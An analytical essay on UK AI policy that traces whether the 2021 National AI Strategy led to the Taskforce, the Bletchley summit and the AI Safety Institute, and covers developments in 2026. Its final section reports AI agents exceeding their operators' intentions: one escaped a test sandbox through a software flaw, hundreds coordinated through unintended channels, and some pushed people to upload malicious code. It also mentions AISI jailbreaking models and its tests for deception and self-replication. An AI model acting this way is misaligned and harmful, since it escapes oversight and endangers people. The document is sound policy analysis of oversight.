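In July 2024 DSIT asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, to draw up a plan for AI opportunities. His AI Opportunities Action Plan made 50 recommendations. Ministers replied to them in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. Clifford's plan covers many of the same subjects as the 2021 strategy: compute, data, skills, visas, regulators, and AI in public services.

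A year later, the UK government reported, again by its own count, that it had met 38 of the 50 actions, though "met" can mean several things. One-third of chest X-rays in the health service now involve AI, which patients might notice. Ministers had designated five "AI Growth Zones" for data centres, but much of the building was still to come. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded overall delivery "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The government did keep a public dashboard for all 50 actions and publish its annual report on time, neither of which it did for the 2021 strategy.

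The government does not seem to have formally withdrawn the strategy, but in practice the January 2025 plan replaced it about a third of the way through its ten years. In the forewords and introduction to the 2026 progress report, ministers measured themselves only against the newer plan. That is normal after a change of government, and some of the strategy's products, such as the transparency standard, survived. But the strategy's ten-year horizon was its main claim to being different from an ordinary spending plan, and no later government appears to have felt bound by it.

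The 2025 plan may not last much longer. DSIT, which was responsible for it, ceased to exist within 18 months. In July 2026 Burnham gave the "direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI" to a new AI Taskforce in his office, under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The UK government's press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, mentions neither the 2021 strategy nor the 2025 plan.

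## Whether it led to the Taskforce, Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Whether the bodies set up in 2023 count as late delivery of the strategy's safety promises depends on their origins. The dates matter because ministers changed the first body's main purpose within about two months of funding it.

### From April to November 2023

In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, made the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in foundation models. Ministers wanted "sovereign capabilities", which roughly means Britain not having to depend on foreign companies for this technology, and they wanted businesses and public services to adopt it. They also talked about safety, but mostly as a quality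 the models should have.

The emphasis changed in June, when Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair the Taskforce. In March, Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sunak still spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was blunter when he appealed for recruits: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", he wrote, in a thread quoted in the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. Ministers had announced that £100 million in April.

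Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, whose 29 signatories included the US, China and the EU, recognised particular risks from the most capable models. Several governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing.

The same month, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI took over the safety research, while the work on public-sector uses and British capability stayed in the science department, DSIT. The work DSIT kept had been the Taskforce's main stated purpose in April.

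In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the ministerial statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister warned that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from hackers and terrorists, though the new name might suggest a focus only on the latter.

### Forerunner or fresh start

There are two arguments for seeing the strategy as a forerunner. One is that it made AGI risk a respectable subject in government, since officials could point to a command paper that took it seriously. The other is that it named jobs the Taskforce and AISI later did, such as tracking AI progress and working with the security services on catastrophic risks.

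The case for a fresh start rests on events between November 2022 and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. The pause letter followed in March. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. All three signed a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak had announced the summit and appointed Hogarth by 18 June.

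The timing suggests that the Taskforce's turn to safety was a fresh start rather than a result of the strategy. The strategy had been government policy for 19 months when ministers funded a Taskforce whose main purpose was not safety. The Taskforce changed between April and June 2023 while the strategy's text stayed the same, so the text can't explain the change. It might explain why officials were receptive when Sunak became interested, but that is a weaker claim and much harder to test.

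The fullest published history, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), also suggests that the Taskforce was a fresh start, though its subject is regulation and it does not try to settle whether the strategy led to the Taskforce. It describes the 2021 strategy as mainly about bias, transparency and jobs, with "a section at the end" that proposed future work on catastrophic risks, and does not mention that section again. According to this history, ChatGPT was the "watershed moment", Sunak was well placed to respond because of his connections in Silicon Valley, and the Taskforce borrowed its operating model from the government's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce.

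Markus Anderljung contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, the think-tank report that some people credit with the strategy's AGI passages. He therefore had more reason than most historians to notice if a link led from those passages to AISI, and a small personal interest in pointing it out. He and his co-authors did not draw such a link, which is modest evidence against one.

Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, complained in 2023 that "a long gestation period of national AI policymaking" had produced only a "minimal proposal". He meant the White Paper on regulation, which he thought would leave the development of AI unregulated. He was right that the 2021 commitments on governance had led to this White Paper by that spring.

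### What the founding documents cite

Ministers did not mention the strategy in AISI's founding paper. Donelan's foreword begins with ChatGPT, which she called "a Sputnik moment for humanity", adding that "we were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress". The admission is awkward because the government had promised two years earlier to monitor AI in a "more precise and timely" way. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) did not mention the strategy in its first progress report either. In that report, Hogarth described "a standing start".

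The summit's background papers show the same gap. The Government Office for Science prepared one of them, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts. Its 189 references include the national semiconductor strategy but not the National AI Strategy. The paper also moved away from the National AI Strategy's central concept. It argued that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, and a model could be very dangerous without matching humans at everything.

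Missing citations are not very strong evidence, because new prime ministers like to present their projects as new, and a paper can be based on ideas it doesn't cite. But AISI's founding paper does refer to the White Paper, so ministers were not avoiding earlier policy altogether.

Official accounts now date the institute's origins to 2023. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that AISI "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park", an account that omits even the Taskforce. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the credit to Sunak, who is from the rival party, according to a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

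Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* traced the Taskforce's first announcement to the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, which ministers had updated in March 2023. That review was separate from the National AI Strategy, so the Taskforce may have had a different origin.

### Who did the work

None of the staff Hogarth named in his first report came from the Office for AI. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run Sunak's domestic private office. Its research director, Yarin Gal, was an Oxford machine-learning researcher, and most of the other researchers had worked at AI companies or safety organisations.

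The link to *Future Proof* is stronger. Three people contributed to its AI chapter. One of them, Jade Leung, joined the government in October 2023 and became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The other two worked outside government. Jess Whittlestone went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and in 2024 she criticised the government for moving too slowly on regulation. Anderljung, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was lead author on a 2023 paper about "frontier AI regulation". The term caught on that year, and the government put "frontier" in the Taskforce's name.

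Other names recur too. Stuart Russell, whose book the strategy cites, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who welcomed the strategy in 2021, both signed the pause letter. Demis Hassabis advised the Office for AI before the strategy, met Sunak in May 2023 as head of Google DeepMind, and was one of the people Burnham telephoned in November 2026.

This pattern could also arise if the AGI passages and AISI had a common cause. A fairly small group of researchers and company founders, many of them in London, Oxford and Cambridge, had been making the same argument to the government for years. They may have persuaded it to include a few sentences in the 2021 strategy and then, when ChatGPT made ministers more receptive, to set up an institute in 2023.

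### Money, staff and computing power

The strategy's safety actions had no budget, so there was no money to pass on. AISI's funding came from the Taskforce. Ministers promised to continue the 2024–25 amount every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

The Taskforce inherited almost no specialist staff either. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, and by his count one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and by the second progress report, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, they had 150. By spring 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

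Hogarth had an interest in making the starting point look low, because he was presenting the Taskforce as a "start-up inside government". His count also leaves out the policy staff of the Office for AI and any experts at GCHQ. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the strategy's promise to evaluate technical expertise in government. An evaluation would have quickly revealed this gap. If officials carried one out, they don't seem to have acted on it before April 2023.

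Computing power is the one material link between the strategy and AISI that the documents support well. AISI received priority access to the AI Research Resource, which ministers funded after the compute review that the strategy had promised. That promise came from the strategy's investment pillar and had nothing to do with the passages on AGI.

### How closely the functions match

On paper, the strategy's four safety actions all have a counterpart in the institutions of 2023.

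| Safety action in the strategy | Closest counterpart in 2023 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning for AI safety | AISI's mission to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI | A permanent institution with its own researchers |
| Assess long-term risks across government, including expertise and infrastructure | A Central AI Risk Function in DSIT | Ministers also hired experts and gave them computing power |
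| Monitor progress more precisely and quickly | AISI's tests of advanced models, meant partly as an early warning | Access to the companies' own models |
| Work with security bodies, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks | The Taskforce's advisory board, where the director of GCHQ sat with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio | A standing board with named members |

The strategy's actions do match what the government later did, but this is weak evidence of influence, because any government that became worried about AI would watch the technology, hire people who understood it and talk to its intelligence agencies. An odd or specific detail that appeared in both would be better evidence, but the strategy's actions are too vague to include one.

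The strategy contains nothing like the most distinctive work of 2023, AISI's plan to test whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines without help, or adapt to human attempts to intervene. These tests turn the worry about non-aligned AI into something researchers can measure. The closest precedent is *Future Proof*, a think tank report that proposed stress tests, technical experts and free compute. If any 2021 text was a blueprint for AISI, *Future Proof* has a better claim than the strategy.

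The Central AI Risk Function is more plausibly a result of the strategy. The strategy promised the White Paper, the White Paper proposed central functions of this kind, and by November 2023 DSIT had set one up. Each step is on the public record. But the function is a departmental unit that collects risk assessments, and few people have it in mind when they call the strategy a forerunner.

The remaining claim is that the strategy's 2021 sentence on AGI made the subject respectable. Boris Johnson, whose government published the strategy, had already asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". As Ritchie and colleagues note, no policy followed immediately. If the 2021 sentence had made the subject safe for officials, some of them should have used it over the next 18 months, but the 2022 Action Plan left it out. In November 2023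 Donelan still called some of the risks "contentious and polarising", and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on why it can be worth it "to take science fiction seriously". The strategy had included much the same apology two years earlier. The sentence may have helped individual officials in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

### The Lords' proposal for a summit

The Bletchley summit could instead be traced to a proposal older than the strategy. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI proposed that Britain bring countries together to discuss the ethical use of AI, starting with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues write that the idea "eventually came to pass" at Bletchley, and that the company heads who met Sunak were "echoing" it.

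The Lords have the better claim to have led to the summit, since they proposed an international meeting and gave it a place and a date. But they wanted it to cover the ethical use of existing systems and had dismissed superintelligence as a distraction, whereas Bletchley was about the dangers of the most capable future models. There is also no sign that the company heads or Sunak had the Lords' report in mind.

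The comparison is useful mainly for testing the claim that the strategy was a forerunner of AISI. It seems more sensible to credit neither the strategy with AISI nor the Lords with the summit without further evidence. If resemblance were enough to credit the strategy, it would also be enough to credit the Lords, who thought the risks discussed at the summit were far-fetched.

### The AGI statement in late 2026

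Five years after the strategy, British ministers discuss loss of control as a current problem. On 7 September 2026 Narayan reported several cases over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported incidents. In one case an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through unintended channels. Some agents tried to get people to take real-world actions, such as uploading malicious code.

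Narayan also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation. Existing security measures and thorough monitoring would, according to Narayan, "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. They were still roughly the kind of failure that the strategy's phrase "non-aligned" describes, because capable systems pursued their assigned tasks in ways their operators would not have approved.

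AISI's own assessment is more worrying. On 29 November its directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they "remain highly uncertain". They reported that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

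The newspaper also attributed to the letter the remark that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, these are Burnham's own words. He had just read out a more cautious passage from the letter, which described the question as "highly uncertain".

The next day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The subject, which the strategy covered in two short passages, is now a top international priority for the prime minister.

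Calling the risk "long term" was a fair summary of expert opinion in 2021. The Government Office for Science found that in surveys between 2011 and 2022, the estimated date for an even chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2068. The label has not strictly been proved wrong, since people still disagree about whether any system counts as AGI, and nobody has yet lost control of one with catastrophic results.

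"Long term" was a poor guide to action, however, and "uncertain" would have been a better word. The experts the same office consulted in 2023 gave dates for AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. With a range that wide, a government should prepare for the early dates as well as the average one, particularly if the preparations take years. By calling the risk "long term" and contrasting it with risks "here and now", the strategy made it easy to put off the cheap early work, such as hiring people who could examine a model.

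Fast progress in AI makes delay more harmful. According to Narayan, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows about fivefold in a year, and the strategy's White Paper was a year late.

AISI can measure this progress, but it cannot make companies cooperate. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release models. In October 2025 Narayan told MPs that it had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament). The arrangement has worked better than one might expect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had thought that a government testing body would probably go "extraordinarily wrong", but was impressed that AISI moved as fast as a start-up.

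But it works only when companies agree. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In a Lords exchange in June 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models and that the company had released one anyway. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch and that the government had advised companies on the risks. Oliver Ritchie, a historian of British AI policy, points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has no power to act even if it finds a serious danger. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement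 gap, says top research group* (2026). In his November announcement, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he did not propose a law to require transparency or testing.
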